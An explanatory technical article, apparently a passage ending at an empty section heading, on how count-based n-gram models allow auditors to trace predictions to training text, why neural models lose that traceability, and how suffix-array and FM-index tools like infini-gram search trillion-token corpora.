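# Recovering the auditability of n-gram models in neural language systems

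## How n-gram models predict from counts and how neural models differ

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. Speech recognisers and translation systems use language models to choose the likelier of two wordings. A chatbot writes by using the model's probabilities to pick a next token, adding it to the text and repeating. The training corpus is all the text used to build the model.

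For most of the field's history, language models were built by counting. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens (a bigram has two, a trigram three), and a count-based model computes its probabilities from how often n-grams occur in the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, trace the idea to the mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and calculated how likely a letter was to be a vowel given the previous one or two letters. Claude Shannon applied n-grams to English words in 1948, and groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon used them in speech recognisers in the 1970s. Today's large language models are neural networks, which compute each probability from millions or billions of learned numbers instead of a table of counts.

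Auditing an output means establishing, from evidence an outsider can check, which training text the output depends on and how. An auditor can look this up for a count-based model because each count corresponds to a list of places in a known corpus, but a neural model has no such list.

### Counting

The basic estimate is a ratio of two counts:

P(w | context) = count(context, w) / count(context)

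This probability is the fraction of the context's occurrences in the corpus that are followed by the token w. The following example uses a corpus of four one-sentence documents.

- D1: the cat sat
- D2: the cat ran
- D3: the cat sat
- D4: the dog sat

The context "the cat" occurs three times, in D1, D2 and D3. "Sat" follows it twice and "ran" once, so the model gives "sat" a probability of 2/3 and "ran" 1/3.

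The context could in principle be everything written so far, but long contexts hardly ever recur. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences. An n-gram model therefore uses only the last n − 1 tokens. A trigram model predicts from two tokens of context, and a 5-gram model from four.

The usual score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text that its builders held out of the training corpus. For a text of N tokens,

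perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

where P(text) is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over three tokens scores 3. To see the arithmetic on the small corpus, take the sentence "the cat sat" (a real test would use new text). Every document begins with "the", so the first token has probability 1; "cat" follows "the" in three cases out of four; "sat" then has 2/3. The product is 1/2 and the perplexity is the cube root of 2, about 1.26.

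Real text is much harder to predict. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million had a perplexity of 962 using word frequencies alone, 170 using bigrams and 109 using trigrams. More context improves prediction a great deal, as long as that context appears in the training corpus.

### When the count is zero

Text often contains word sequences that never occur in the training data. For example, "the dog" occurs once, in D4, where the next word is "sat". The count of "the dog ran" is 0, so the probability of "ran" after "the dog" is 0/1 = 0. One zero makes the probability of the whole text zero and its perplexity infinite. Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, explain that if a language model gives a sentence zero probability, a speech recogniser can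 never choose it, however clearly the speaker said it.

A bigger corpus does not cure the problem. Shakespeare's works run to 884,647 tokens with a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 7 × 10^17 different four-token sequences. Nearly all of them are missing, including a great many that are perfectly good English. Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component*, called sparseness an inherent property of any real text. His remedy, backoff, drops the most distant token of the context whenever the full n-gram is absent, and tries again:

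P(w | context) = discounted count(context, w) / count(context), if the n-gram occurs

P(w | context) = α × P(w | shorter context), if it does not

The discount is needed because probabilities must sum to 1, so giving unseen continuations some probability requires lowering the probability of seen ones. The factor α scales the shorter-context estimates so that they add up to exactly the probability removed.

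Katz decided how much to discount the counts of seen n-grams with a formula of Turing's, based on how many n-grams occur exactly once, twice and so on. He left counts above about five unchanged because he treated them as reliable. *Kneser-Ney Smoothing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment by Church and Gale that supports a simpler method, subtracting a fixed amount. Church and Gale counted bigrams in 22 million words of newswire and then counted the same bigrams in another 22 million words. Bigrams that occurred four times in the first set occurred 3.23 times on average in the second, and those that occurred nine times in the first occurred 8.26 times on average in the second. Subtracting 0.75 from the first count gives a good estimate of the second for nearly the whole range from two to nine.

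After "the dog", "sat" has a count of 1, which the discount cuts to 0.25, leaving 0.75 for other tokens. Since "ran" never follows "the dog", the model backs off to "dog", which "ran" never follows either, and then to the frequency of single tokens. Excluding "sat", the corpus has nine tokens, one of which is "ran". So "ran" gets a probability of 0.75 × 1/9, or about 0.08, instead of zero.

Interpolation, which Jelinek and Mercer had proposed in 1980, mixes the longer and shorter contexts every time, whether or not the count is zero. With one token of context, v, and N tokens in the corpus:

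P(w | v) = λ × count(v, w) / count(v) + (1 − λ) × count(w) / N

If λ is 0.9, then after "dog" the token "ran" gets a probability of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/12, a little under 0.01. Model builders choose λ on held-out text, because on the corpus that supplied the counts the best setting always puts all the weight on the longest context. Katz compared backoff and interpolation on a model built from 750,000 words of office correspondence and found almost no difference, with a trigram perplexity of 88 for backoff and 89 for interpolation. But the test was only 100 sentences long, and Chen and Goodman later showed that the ranking depends on the size of the corpus, with interpolation doing better on small corpora and Katz's backoff on large ones.

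Both methods fall back on how frequent a token is. If "burnish the" and "burnish thou" are both missing from a corpus, this correctly makes "the" more likely, because it is a much more common word. But the method can also be badly wrong. In Chen and Goodman's example, "Francisco" may be a very common token, but it comes only after "San", so giving it a high probability in any other context is a mistake.

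*Improved backing-off for M-gram language modeling* (Kneser and Ney, 1995) proposed shorter-context estimates designed for backing off. The method replaces the number of times a token occurs with its continuation count, the number of different tokens that it follows. In the four documents, "cat" occurs three times, as often as "sat", but always after "the", so its continuation count is 1. "Sat" follows both "cat" and "dog", so its count is 2. "Ran" follows only "cat", so its count is 1. The count is also 1 for "dog", and it is 0 for "the", which never follows another token. These counts add up to 5, the number of different bigrams in the corpus. Dividing each count by this total gives a continuation probability of 2/5 for "sat" and 1/5 for "ran".

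The interpolated form of Kneser-Ney smoothing combines this with the fixed discount d:

P(w | v) = max(count(v, w) − d, 0) / count(v) + λ(v) × continuation probability of w

λ(v) = d × (number of different tokens that follow v) / count(v)

The weight λ(v) is just the probability that the discount set free. For v = "dog" and d = 0.75, one token follows "dog" and "dog" occurs once, so λ is 0.75. "Sat" gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/5 = 0.55, and "ran" gets 0 + 0.75 × 1/5 = 0.15. Here are the four estimates for the token after "dog", side by side:

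| Next token | Raw counts | Backoff | Interpolation | Kneser-Ney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 1 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| ran | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| cat | 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| dog | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| the | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 |

Backoff makes "the" the most likely token after "dog" because "the" is the most common token in the corpus. This is the same fault as with "Francisco", exaggerated here because the corpus has only twelve tokens. Kneser-Ney avoids it. The version used here gives "the" a probability of zero after "dog", but the full version avoids the zero by also mixing in a small equal share for every token in the vocabulary. In Chen and Goodman's experiments, a modified Kneser-Ney with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more consistently beat every other method they tried, and it became the standard for n-gram models.

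Later work mostly made the models larger. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens, producing tables of as many as 300 billion n-grams, none longer than five tokens. They used a cruder rule called Stupid Backoff, which takes the raw ratio of counts, without any discount, if the n-gram exists and otherwise multiplies the shorter-context score by a fixed 0.4. The scores no longer sum to 1, but they take little computation.

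Tables of n-gram counts were limited to sequences of about five tokens because their size grows almost exponentially with n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes. The paper's ∞-gram model searches the text directly instead of using a table, and predicts from the longest ending of the prompt found anywhere in the corpus.

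### What a neural model computes instead

A neural language model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training sets their values using the corpus, and the model can then make predictions without it.

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, built an early one that is small enough to describe in full. Each token in a vocabulary of about 17,000 has its own vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. To predict the next token, the model takes the vectors of the last few tokens, joins them end to end, multiplies them by a grid of weights and passes the results through a function that squeezes each one into the range from −1 to 1. What comes out is another list of numbers that stands for the whole context, the context vector or hidden state. A second grid of weights turns the context vector into one score for every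 token in the vocabulary. Finally a function called softmax makes the scores into probabilities, raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum:

P(w | context) = e^(score of w) / (sum of e^(score) over the vocabulary)

Current models compute the context's vector in a far more elaborate way, and they take in thousands of tokens of context, while this earlier model took at most five. They still convert the context to a vector and the vector to probabilities.

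Training starts from random parameters. The model predicts the next token at some place in the corpus, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that is really there. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If "sat" comes next and the model gave it 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at 1 it would be 0. (Average the loss over a held-out text, raise e to that power, and the result is the perplexity.) The program then computes the gradient, which records for each parameter how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

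new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

When the network of Bengio and colleagues trains on D2 and reaches "ran", the update raises the score of "ran", lowers the score of every other token in the vocabulary, and changes the weights that produce the context vector. The network reuses those weights each time it predicts a token, so this one example affects every later prediction. The update leaves only the vectors of tokens outside the current context unchanged. Modern training computes each gradient from a batch of many passages, so each step combines their effects and changes practically all the parameters. The next batch starts from the updated parameters. Nothing in the finished parameters records which passage caused which part of the change.

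### Why neural models replaced counts

Counts cannot carry evidence from one wording to another. In the table above, Kneser-Ney gives "ran", "cat" and "dog" the same probability, 0.15, after "dog". A reader of the four documents would probably rate "ran" higher, because cats and dogs appear in the same kinds of sentence and a cat runs in D2. The counts for "dog" cannot use D2, because D2 does not contain "dog".

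A neural model can apply what it learns from one sentence to others with similar words. Bengio and colleagues give the example that seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in training should make "A dog was running in a room" more probable, although the two sentences share almost no words. During training, tokens that play similar roles end up with similar vectors, and because the model computes probabilities from these vectors with a smooth function, similar vectors give similar probabilities. Each training sentence therefore raises the probability of a huge number of similar sentences as well as its own. This also applies to whole contexts. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) observe in *Generalization through Memorization* that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for essentially the same next words. A neural model can give these two contexts nearby vectors, whereas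 an n-gram model counts them as unrelated strings.

The other reason was size. Each extra token of context multiplies the number of possible table entries by the size of the vocabulary, whereas the 2003 network's parameters grew only in proportion to the length of the context, so it could use more context. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of English text, going from two tokens of context to four improved the network but barely improved the n-gram models.

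Neural models at first improved only modestly on n-gram models. On the Brown corpus, Bengio and colleagues reported a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the figures were 109 and 117. Both neural scores came from mixing the network's predictions with those of an interpolated trigram model; the best network on its own reached 268 on Brown. Training was also slow, with five passes over the news corpus taking about three weeks on 40 processors. Faster hardware and better designs later gave neural models a clear lead. In 2019, Khandelwal and colleagues started from a network with 247 million parameters, more than two for each of the 103 million Wikipedia tokens in its training corpus. Its perplexity on held-out articles was 18.65.

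Sharing evidence between similar words lowered the perplexity, but it also broke the link between a prediction and a place in the text. Suppose a neural model trained on the four documents gives "ran" a fairly high probability after "the dog", even though "the dog ran" never appears in them. The prediction comes partly from D2, because the model treats "cat" and "dog" as similar, and D1, D3 and D4 helped it learn that similarity.

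## What counts let an auditor check

The link between a prediction and a place in the text consists of five separate properties. They are easy to confuse because a raw count-based model has all five, but a system can have some without the others. The four documents can illustrate each one. D1 and D3 read "the cat sat", D2 reads "the cat ran", and D4 reads "the dog sat", so raw counts give "sat" a probability of 2/3 after "the cat".

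Occurrence is whether, where and how often a piece of text appears in the training corpus. "Cat sat" occurs twice, starting at the second token of D1 and of D3. "Dog ran" does not occur. These facts about the corpus hold whatever model anyone trains on it.

Contribution is the share of a predicted probability that comes from a given training passage. The 2/3 consists of 1/3 from one position in D1 and 1/3 from one position in D3.

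The removal effect is how an output would change if a given document had not been in the training corpus. Delete D1, and "the cat" occurs twice, once before "sat", so 2/3 becomes exactly 1/2. Contribution and removal effect are different numbers, as the results for all four documents make clear:

| Document | Contribution to "sat" | Probability of "sat" without the document | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
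| D1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| D2 | 0 | 1 | +1/3 |
| D3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| D4 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

D2 adds nothing to the count for "sat", but it has the largest removal effect because it supplies one of the three occurrences of the context. Removal effects are also not additive. Deleting D1 or D3 alone lowers the probability of "sat" by 1/6, but deleting both lowers it by 2/3, to zero.

Evidence strength is the amount of matching training text behind a prediction. "Sat" has a raw probability of 1 after "the dog", which looks more certain than 2/3, but it rests on a single sentence. The probability would also be 1 if there were a thousand copies of D4. With a count-based model, the auditor can see the count as well as the probability, and how much context the model dropped before finding a match. A count of 1 is a poor guide. In Church and Gale's newswire experiment, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026)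 report in *Speech and Language Processing*, bigrams that occurred once in the first 22 million words occurred only 0.448 times on average in the next 22 million. The length of the match matters too. When Liu and colleagues tested their ∞-gram model on human-written text, it gave the actual next token more than half the probability in 47% of cases, and in over 75% of cases where it had matched at least 15 tokens of context. How often the matching context occurred made little difference.

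Recomputation means that an outsider can derive the same prediction from the corpus and the published method. Anyone with the four sentences can do this by counting and dividing. Because the counts are whole numbers, two people who follow the same rule get the same fraction on any computer.

### Whether every prediction has a complete list of sources

With raw counts, every prediction of an n-gram model has a complete list of sources, because each probability is a function of counts and each count comes from a list of positions in the corpus. This is the case for calling n-gram models transparent. But raw counts give zero probability to sequences missing from the corpus, which makes a model useless. Practical models therefore smooth the counts, which complicates the case for transparency.

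Interpolation uses weights that are not counts. With one token of context and λ = 0.9, "sat" after "cat" gets 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 3/12 = 0.625. With λ = 0.5, the same four documents give it 0.46. Builders tune λ on held-out text, which the counts do not include. A real model has many such weights. Chen and Goodman explain that a context seen thousands of times should get a high λ and one seen once a low λ, and that builders group contexts by frequency because there is never enough text to tune a weight for each. An auditor who has the corpus but neither the weights nor the held-out text cannot recompute the prediction. The builders can easily fix this by publishing the weights. Each document's contribution is still easy to calculate because the formula is a sum, but more documents contribute. D4 now adds 0.1 × 1/12, or about 0.008, to the probability of "sat" after "cat", although it does not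 contain "cat".

Under Kneser-Ney smoothing, D4 has a larger effect. With a discount of 0.75, the probability of "sat" after "cat" is:

with D4: (2 − 0.75)/3 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.617

without D4: (2 − 0.75)/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.583

The first term, which comes from the occurrences of "cat sat", stays the same. The second changes because deleting D4 reduces the number of different tokens that "sat" follows from two to one, and the number of different bigrams from five to three. The probability of "ran" after "cat" rises from 0.183 to 0.25. So deleting a sentence about a dog changes the predictions after "cat".

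Continuation counts also make contribution ambiguous. "Cat" adds one to the continuation count of "sat", however many times "cat sat" occurs. Deleting D1 or D3 alone leaves the count at 2, because the other still contains the bigram. An auditor can list both positions but has to choose a rule for dividing the credit between them, and the formula doesn't determine which rule is right.

Then there is the discount itself. Chen and Goodman give a formula for it, from Ney, Essen and Kneser:

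d = n₁ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different n-grams that occur exactly once and exactly twice in the corpus. In the four documents three bigrams occur once and one occurs twice, so d is 0.6. Without D4 there is one of each, and d is 1/3. If the builders use this formula and recompute it after the deletion, removing D4 *raises* "sat" after "cat", from 0.627 to 0.630. With the fixed discount it went down. In a corpus of any size one document hardly moves d, but strictly speaking every n-gram that occurs once or twice anywhere is a source of every prediction.

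The complete list of sources therefore exists, but for a smoothed model it may include the whole corpus, with a few positions supplying most of the probability and many supplying very little. An auditor can still compute the removal effect exactly, because the counts are sums over documents. The auditor subtracts D4's n-grams and recalculates whatever depends on the counts, including any weights the builders would have retuned. Cao and Yang describe the general principle in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). If a model depends on its training data only through a small number of sums, subtracting an example from each sum and updating the model removes the example completely. They applied this to Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, and removed one bad example in less than a second, when retraining without it took over a day.

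### Tables without their sources

An auditor can use a count to find each occurrence of a sequence only if someone recorded the positions. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) announced that Google would publish n-gram counts from 1.02 trillion words of public web pages. The release had 1.18 billion five-word sequences. It left out sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times and discarded words that occurred fewer than 200 times, so a missing five-word sequence may have occurred 39 times or never. The table gives "ceramics collected by" a count of 52 but does not identify the pages. Someone who had saved an old web page could subtract its sequences from the counts, but could not confirm that Google had included the page.

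Builders also pruned tables by removing the n-grams that contributed least to prediction. In *Entropy-based Pruning of Backoff Language Models*, Stolcke computed, for each n-gram, how much the model's perplexity would rise if the model backed off for it. He then deleted the n-grams for which the rise was below a threshold and recalculated the backoff weights. This cut a speech recogniser's language model to 26% of its size, and its four-word sequences from 3.3 million to 0.7 million, with no increase in recognition errors. But an auditor of the pruned model may find that an n-gram that occurred in the corpus gets its probability by the same backoff rule as one that never did. The method needs only the model, so a builder can apply it long after the corpus has gone.

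Liu and colleagues avoid these losses by keeping the text and counting n-grams on request. Their indexes cover 5 trillion tokens and at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, their software counts a given n-gram and finds all its positions in under 20 milliseconds on average.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two senses in which a person might be able to follow a model. The whole model may be small enough to take in, or a single prediction may need little enough computation to work through by hand. A large decision tree can meet the second condition without the first, because each prediction follows just one path from root to leaf. A large n-gram model is an extreme case. No one could survey all of it, but a person can reproduce any one of its predictions with a few lookups and some arithmetic. It is transparent only through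 individual queries, so an auditor has to know what to look for.

An auditor also can't establish from a count that a statement is true. If a corpus contains only the sentences "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", a trigram model gives "Italy" a probability of 1/2 after "is in", so it will sometimes write "Paris is in Italy". Every three-token sequence in that false sentence occurs in the corpus, though the full sentence doesn't. Even a sentence that occurs many times may be a common mistake or copied from a single page.

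### The same properties in a neural model

Now suppose a neural network trains on the four documents. Anyone who has the corpus can still check whether a phrase occurs in it, but finding "the dog sat" in D4 no longer shows that the network's prediction came from D4.

The network's formula has no counterpart to contribution. An n-gram probability is a sum with a term for each position, whereas the network's probability comes from parameters that each mix the effects of many documents. Every update after the one from D2 also depends on D2. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) gives this dependence as one reason why a document's effect can't simply be removed. Influence functions are used to estimate such effects, but they have their own difficulties.

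The removal effect is still meaningful, but it cannot be calculated by subtraction. Bourtoule and colleagues regard retraining from scratch without the document as the most convincing way to get a model free of it, unless the builders saved the parameters from before the document first appeared in training. Some later designs limit how much retraining a deletion needs.

Retraining does not produce a single result either. Because the starting parameters and the batches are random, training can end at many different solutions that fit the corpus about equally well. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define a successful deletion as one where training with the document and then deleting it produces the same distribution of models as training without it. If the original network gave "sat" a probability of 0.62 and a network retrained without D1 gives it 0.60, the difference may come from the missing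 document or from randomness in training. An auditor would need several training runs with D1 and several without it to tell.

The softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, discards the strength of the evidence. Suppose a network can choose only between "sat" and "ran". Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this as a loss of "absolute evidence scale" and gives it as the reason that methods that measure uncertainty from probabilities do badly.

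One response is to go back to the scores. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) treats the scores of the highest-scoring tokens as if they were counts and adds them up to get the total evidence. In the example, the total is 3 for the first pair of scores and 23 for the second, so it distinguishes cases that the probabilities do not. The method may well help spot answers that a model is unsure of. But a total of 3 does not mean three passages. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not tie the overall level of the scores to an amount of text, and there are no positions for an auditor to look up.

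Repeating a neural model's training is harder than recomputing counts, though more feasible than people sometimes suppose. An outsider needs the corpus, the code, the order of the batches, the random starting values and enough computing power. Even then the result may differ, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the rounded total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 at each step and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The processors that run neural networks split long sums in different ways, so they round differently.

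According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally do not guarantee bit-identical results on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a finished model's outputs can differ between types of processor, even when the parameters, prompt and software are identical and the model always picks its most probable token. The number of requests a server handles together can also change the output.

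Engineers have begun to solve these problems. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that gives the same result bit for bit on different kinds of hardware. The paper comes with software for auditing any step of the run on ordinary processors, including Apple's. An outsider can therefore check that training on a given batch of text turned one set of parameters into the next. This is a strong form of recomputation, and it rules out a builder misreporting what went into an audited step. The outsider still cannot tell from it how much of a prediction came from any one document.

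### Sources that support an output and sources that caused it

Someone who asks where a model's output came from may want a source that supports it or the training text that led the model to produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) define these separately, as corroborative and contributive attribution, in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports what an output says. Depending on the test, the source must contain the same words, contain a paraphrase, or logically entail the output. The source need not be in the training corpus, and it would support the same sentence if a different model had written it. Support establishes that the output is true only if the source is trustworthy.

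Contributive attribution identifies the training data that caused a model to produce an output, by comparing the model with one trained without a given source. One version measures how much the loss on the output changes. Another depends on whether the output's meaning changes. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would have said "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if that model would have said "3,475,000 metres", which means the same.

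In a model built on raw counts, one list of positions serves both purposes. An auditor who asks why "sat" followed "the cat" looks up "the cat sat" and finds D1 and D3. Both contain the output word for word, so they corroborate it in the exact-match sense. They also supply all of its probability, and deleting either one raises the loss on "sat" from 0.41 to 0.69. The same search shows that D2 lowered the probability, because "the cat" is followed by "ran" there.

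Even in an n-gram model, the documents that support an output are not always the ones that influenced it. Each token of "Paris is in Italy" has contributing positions in the training text, but no document supports the whole sentence. Kneser-Ney smoothing also lets D4 affect "sat" after "cat" without containing "cat sat". In a neural model, the supporting and influential documents can be completely different. A document can state exactly what the model wrote and have had no measurable effect on it, while documents on other subjects did. Some audits need both kinds of evidence. For example, Worledge and colleagues count a passage as memorised only if the output matches it exactly and the passage had a large influence on the output.

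### Whether n-gram models were auditable only because they were weak

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it of little use, on the grounds that traceability comes from failing to generalise and a model good enough to be worth auditing will not have it. The list of sources behind an n-gram prediction is short because the model ignores everything except the last few tokens and treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated strings. Each step towards better prediction made the list longer. Interpolation gave D4 a small share in a prediction about cats, and Kneser-Ney gave it a larger effect. A neural network goes much further in the same direction.

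Lipton's analysis partly supports this. Linear models are considered easy to interpret, but they often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as neural networks, which leaves their parts without an intuitive meaning. Lipton also warns that some arguments against black-box models would rule out anything able to match human abilities on complex tasks.

The ∞-gram model partly overcomes the weakness of earlier n-gram models and is at least as easy to audit. Trained on the same 360 billion tokens, a 5-gram model correctly predicted the next token of human writing 29% of the time, and the ∞-gram model 47%. That is still less accurate than a modern neural network, and Liu and colleagues found that their model was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but not very good at recalling facts.

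A better answer starts from Lipton's demand that anyone making a claim about interpretability specify which kind they mean. The objection is weak against occurrence, which depends on access to the corpus, and against recomputation, which *OPEN-1B* achieves for a neural model. A removal effect is well defined for a model of any strength, although measuring it may require several training runs. The objection is largely right about contribution. If a prediction draws on resemblances among thousands of passages, a short list of its sources would be wrong.

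Evidence strength is the difficult case, because generalisation changes what an auditor should count. The count of "the dog ran" is zero, but D2 is some evidence for the phrase, and a neural model may in effect use D2 that way. Anyone can check that the count is exactly zero, but it leaves out the evidence from D2.

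## Searching the training text for a model's output

Occurrence is the easiest property of n-gram models to recover for a neural model, because checking whether a phrase appears in the training text takes only the corpus. The obstacle is the size of the corpus. Five trillion tokens at two bytes each fill 10 terabytes, and reading them once from disk at a gigabyte per second takes almost three hours. A single chatbot answer may contain hundreds of phrases worth looking up.

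Early public search tools covered smaller corpora or gave less detail. In 2023 Piktus and colleagues released a search engine for ROOTS, the multilingual corpus behind the open model BLOOM. That same year Marone and Van Durme proposed Data Portraits, compact records of a corpus that let outsiders test whether a string is in it. A Data Portrait occasionally reports a string that isn't there, and it can't give counts or locations. Getting exact counts and locations from trillions of tokens required an older idea, sorting the text before searching it.

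### Sorting every ending of the text

A suffix of a text is everything from one position to the end. Take the text "aabaca" and number its characters from 1 to 6. It has six suffixes, one starting at each character, and in alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starts at character | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

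The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Each number gives the position in the text where a suffix begins, so the index does not need to store the suffixes themselves.

Every occurrence of a string begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, so all the occurrences of a string form one block of rows. Suffixes that begin with "a" fill rows 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times, at characters 6, 1, 2 and 4. Only row 3 begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once.

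To count a string's occurrences, a program needs to find only the first and last rows of its block, which it does by binary search. For each of the two, it compares the string with the suffix in the middle row of the array, discards the half that can't contain the row it is looking for, and repeats with the rest. Each comparison halves the number of rows left, so each search of an array with a trillion rows takes about 40 comparisons. The first and last rows give the count, and the numbers stored in the block are the positions of every occurrence in the text.

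The same search also gives n-gram probabilities. The block for "ab" lies inside the block for "a", so after counting a context, the program only has to search that block for the context plus the next token. In a trillion-token corpus, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times, always followed by "Approach", the last word of a textbook's title. Raw counts therefore give "Approach" a probability of 1, and a reader can look up all 42 occurrences.

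The infini-gram engine, which Liu and colleagues built to run their ∞-gram model, uses a suffix array of tokens instead of characters. Each token takes two bytes and its entry in the array takes five, so the index takes seven bytes per token. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index is about 10 terabytes. One machine with 128 processors built it in about two days.

The length of an n-gram hardly affects how long it takes to count its occurrences. Liu and colleagues measured 19 milliseconds for both five tokens and a thousand. Fetching data from disk takes nearly all of that time, and comparing a long string then takes little longer than comparing a short one. The index can stay on disk, so a search needs no graphics processors and little memory.

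Building the index needs a lot of memory, because sorting constantly accesses scattered parts of the text. Liu and colleagues therefore split a large corpus into parts, called shards, and build a suffix array for each. A query runs on all the shards at once, and the engine adds up the counts. A user can also combine the indexes of separate corpora this way. To find out what a corpus would contain without certain documents, a user can index just those documents and subtract their counts, which takes much less computation than reindexing the remaining text. For a model built on raw counts, this is enough to compute the effect of removing an entire website.

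The engine also keeps a list of where each document starts, along with details such as its web address. A second binary search on this list finds the document that contains a given position, so an auditor can read it. Users can combine phrases with "and" and "or", for example to find documents that mention both "deep learning" and "natural language processing".

### Compressing the index

Sorted text is fast to search but takes up a lot of space. According to *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a suffix array index is about six times the size of the raw text, and an index made with Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine, is about twice the size of the raw text. Indexes this large are manageable for one model's training data but a serious problem for Common Crawl, a roughly one-petabyte (1,000-terabyte) public archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their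 training text.

Infini-gram mini uses the FM-index, which Ferragina and Manzini devised in 2000 and which is common in bioinformatics. The index compresses the text and makes it searchable at the same time. To see how, add an end marker, $, to "aabaca". The marker sorts before every letter, so it adds a row 0 and leaves the other rows in order. Then write down the character that comes just before each suffix. (Nothing comes before the whole text, so the marker fills that place.)

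| Row | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $ | a |
| 1 | a$ | c |
| 2 | aabaca$ | $ |
| 3 | abaca$ | a |
| 4 | aca$ | b |
| 5 | baca$ | a |
| 6 | ca$ | a |

The last column, "ac$abaa", is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of the text. A program can search the text using this column alone, working backwards from the end of the query. Suppose the query is "aca":

1. The column contains one marker, four a's, one b and one c. Since the rows are in alphabetical order, the suffixes that begin with "a" must fill rows 1 to 4.
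2. The characters before rows 1 to 4 are c, $, a and b. Only one of them is a c, so "ca" occurs once.
3. That c is the first c in the column, so it leads to the first row that begins with "c", which is row 6.
4. The character before row 6 is an a, so "aca" occurs once. It is the fourth a in the column, and it leads to the fourth row that begins with "a". This is row 4, where the suffix is indeed "aca$".

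The jumps work because the a's are in the same order in the first and last columns. In both, they are sorted by the text that follows them. A program can also repeat the jump to recover the whole text from back to front, so the index does not need a separate copy.

The column has as many characters as the text, but it compresses well. Infini-gram mini gives common characters shorter codes and arranges them in a tree that lets it count the a's above any row without unpacking the column. It also keeps only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array. To find the position of a row whose entry is missing, it jumps backwards until it reaches a row that has one, then adds the number of jumps to that entry. The index is 44% of the size of the text, or about 7% of the size of a full suffix array.

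Xu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes of text this way: the Pile and DCLM-baseline, two corpora built for training language models, and the seven Common Crawl releases from January to July 2025. The index takes up 37 terabytes. Building it took the equivalent of 99 days on one machine, or 19 hours on 137 machines, and they estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. According to the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington department where much of the work took place, the team revived a code library that nobody had maintained for almost ten years.

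Searches are slower than with a full suffix array, because the program has to jump once for every character of the query and each jump requires more reading from disk. Strings of up to 10 characters take at most 0.4 seconds to count. A string of 1,000 characters takes 8 seconds in the January 2025 crawl and 25 seconds in DCLM-baseline, which has more shards. Showing 3,000 characters of a matching document can take 4.5 seconds, since the program has to rebuild them from the compressed column. Finding documents that contain two given phrases is impractical. These delays matter little for many audits. University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* applies the software to 1.36 billion news articles from ten years, and a single search gives the exact count of a phrase in each year.

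### Test questions in the training text

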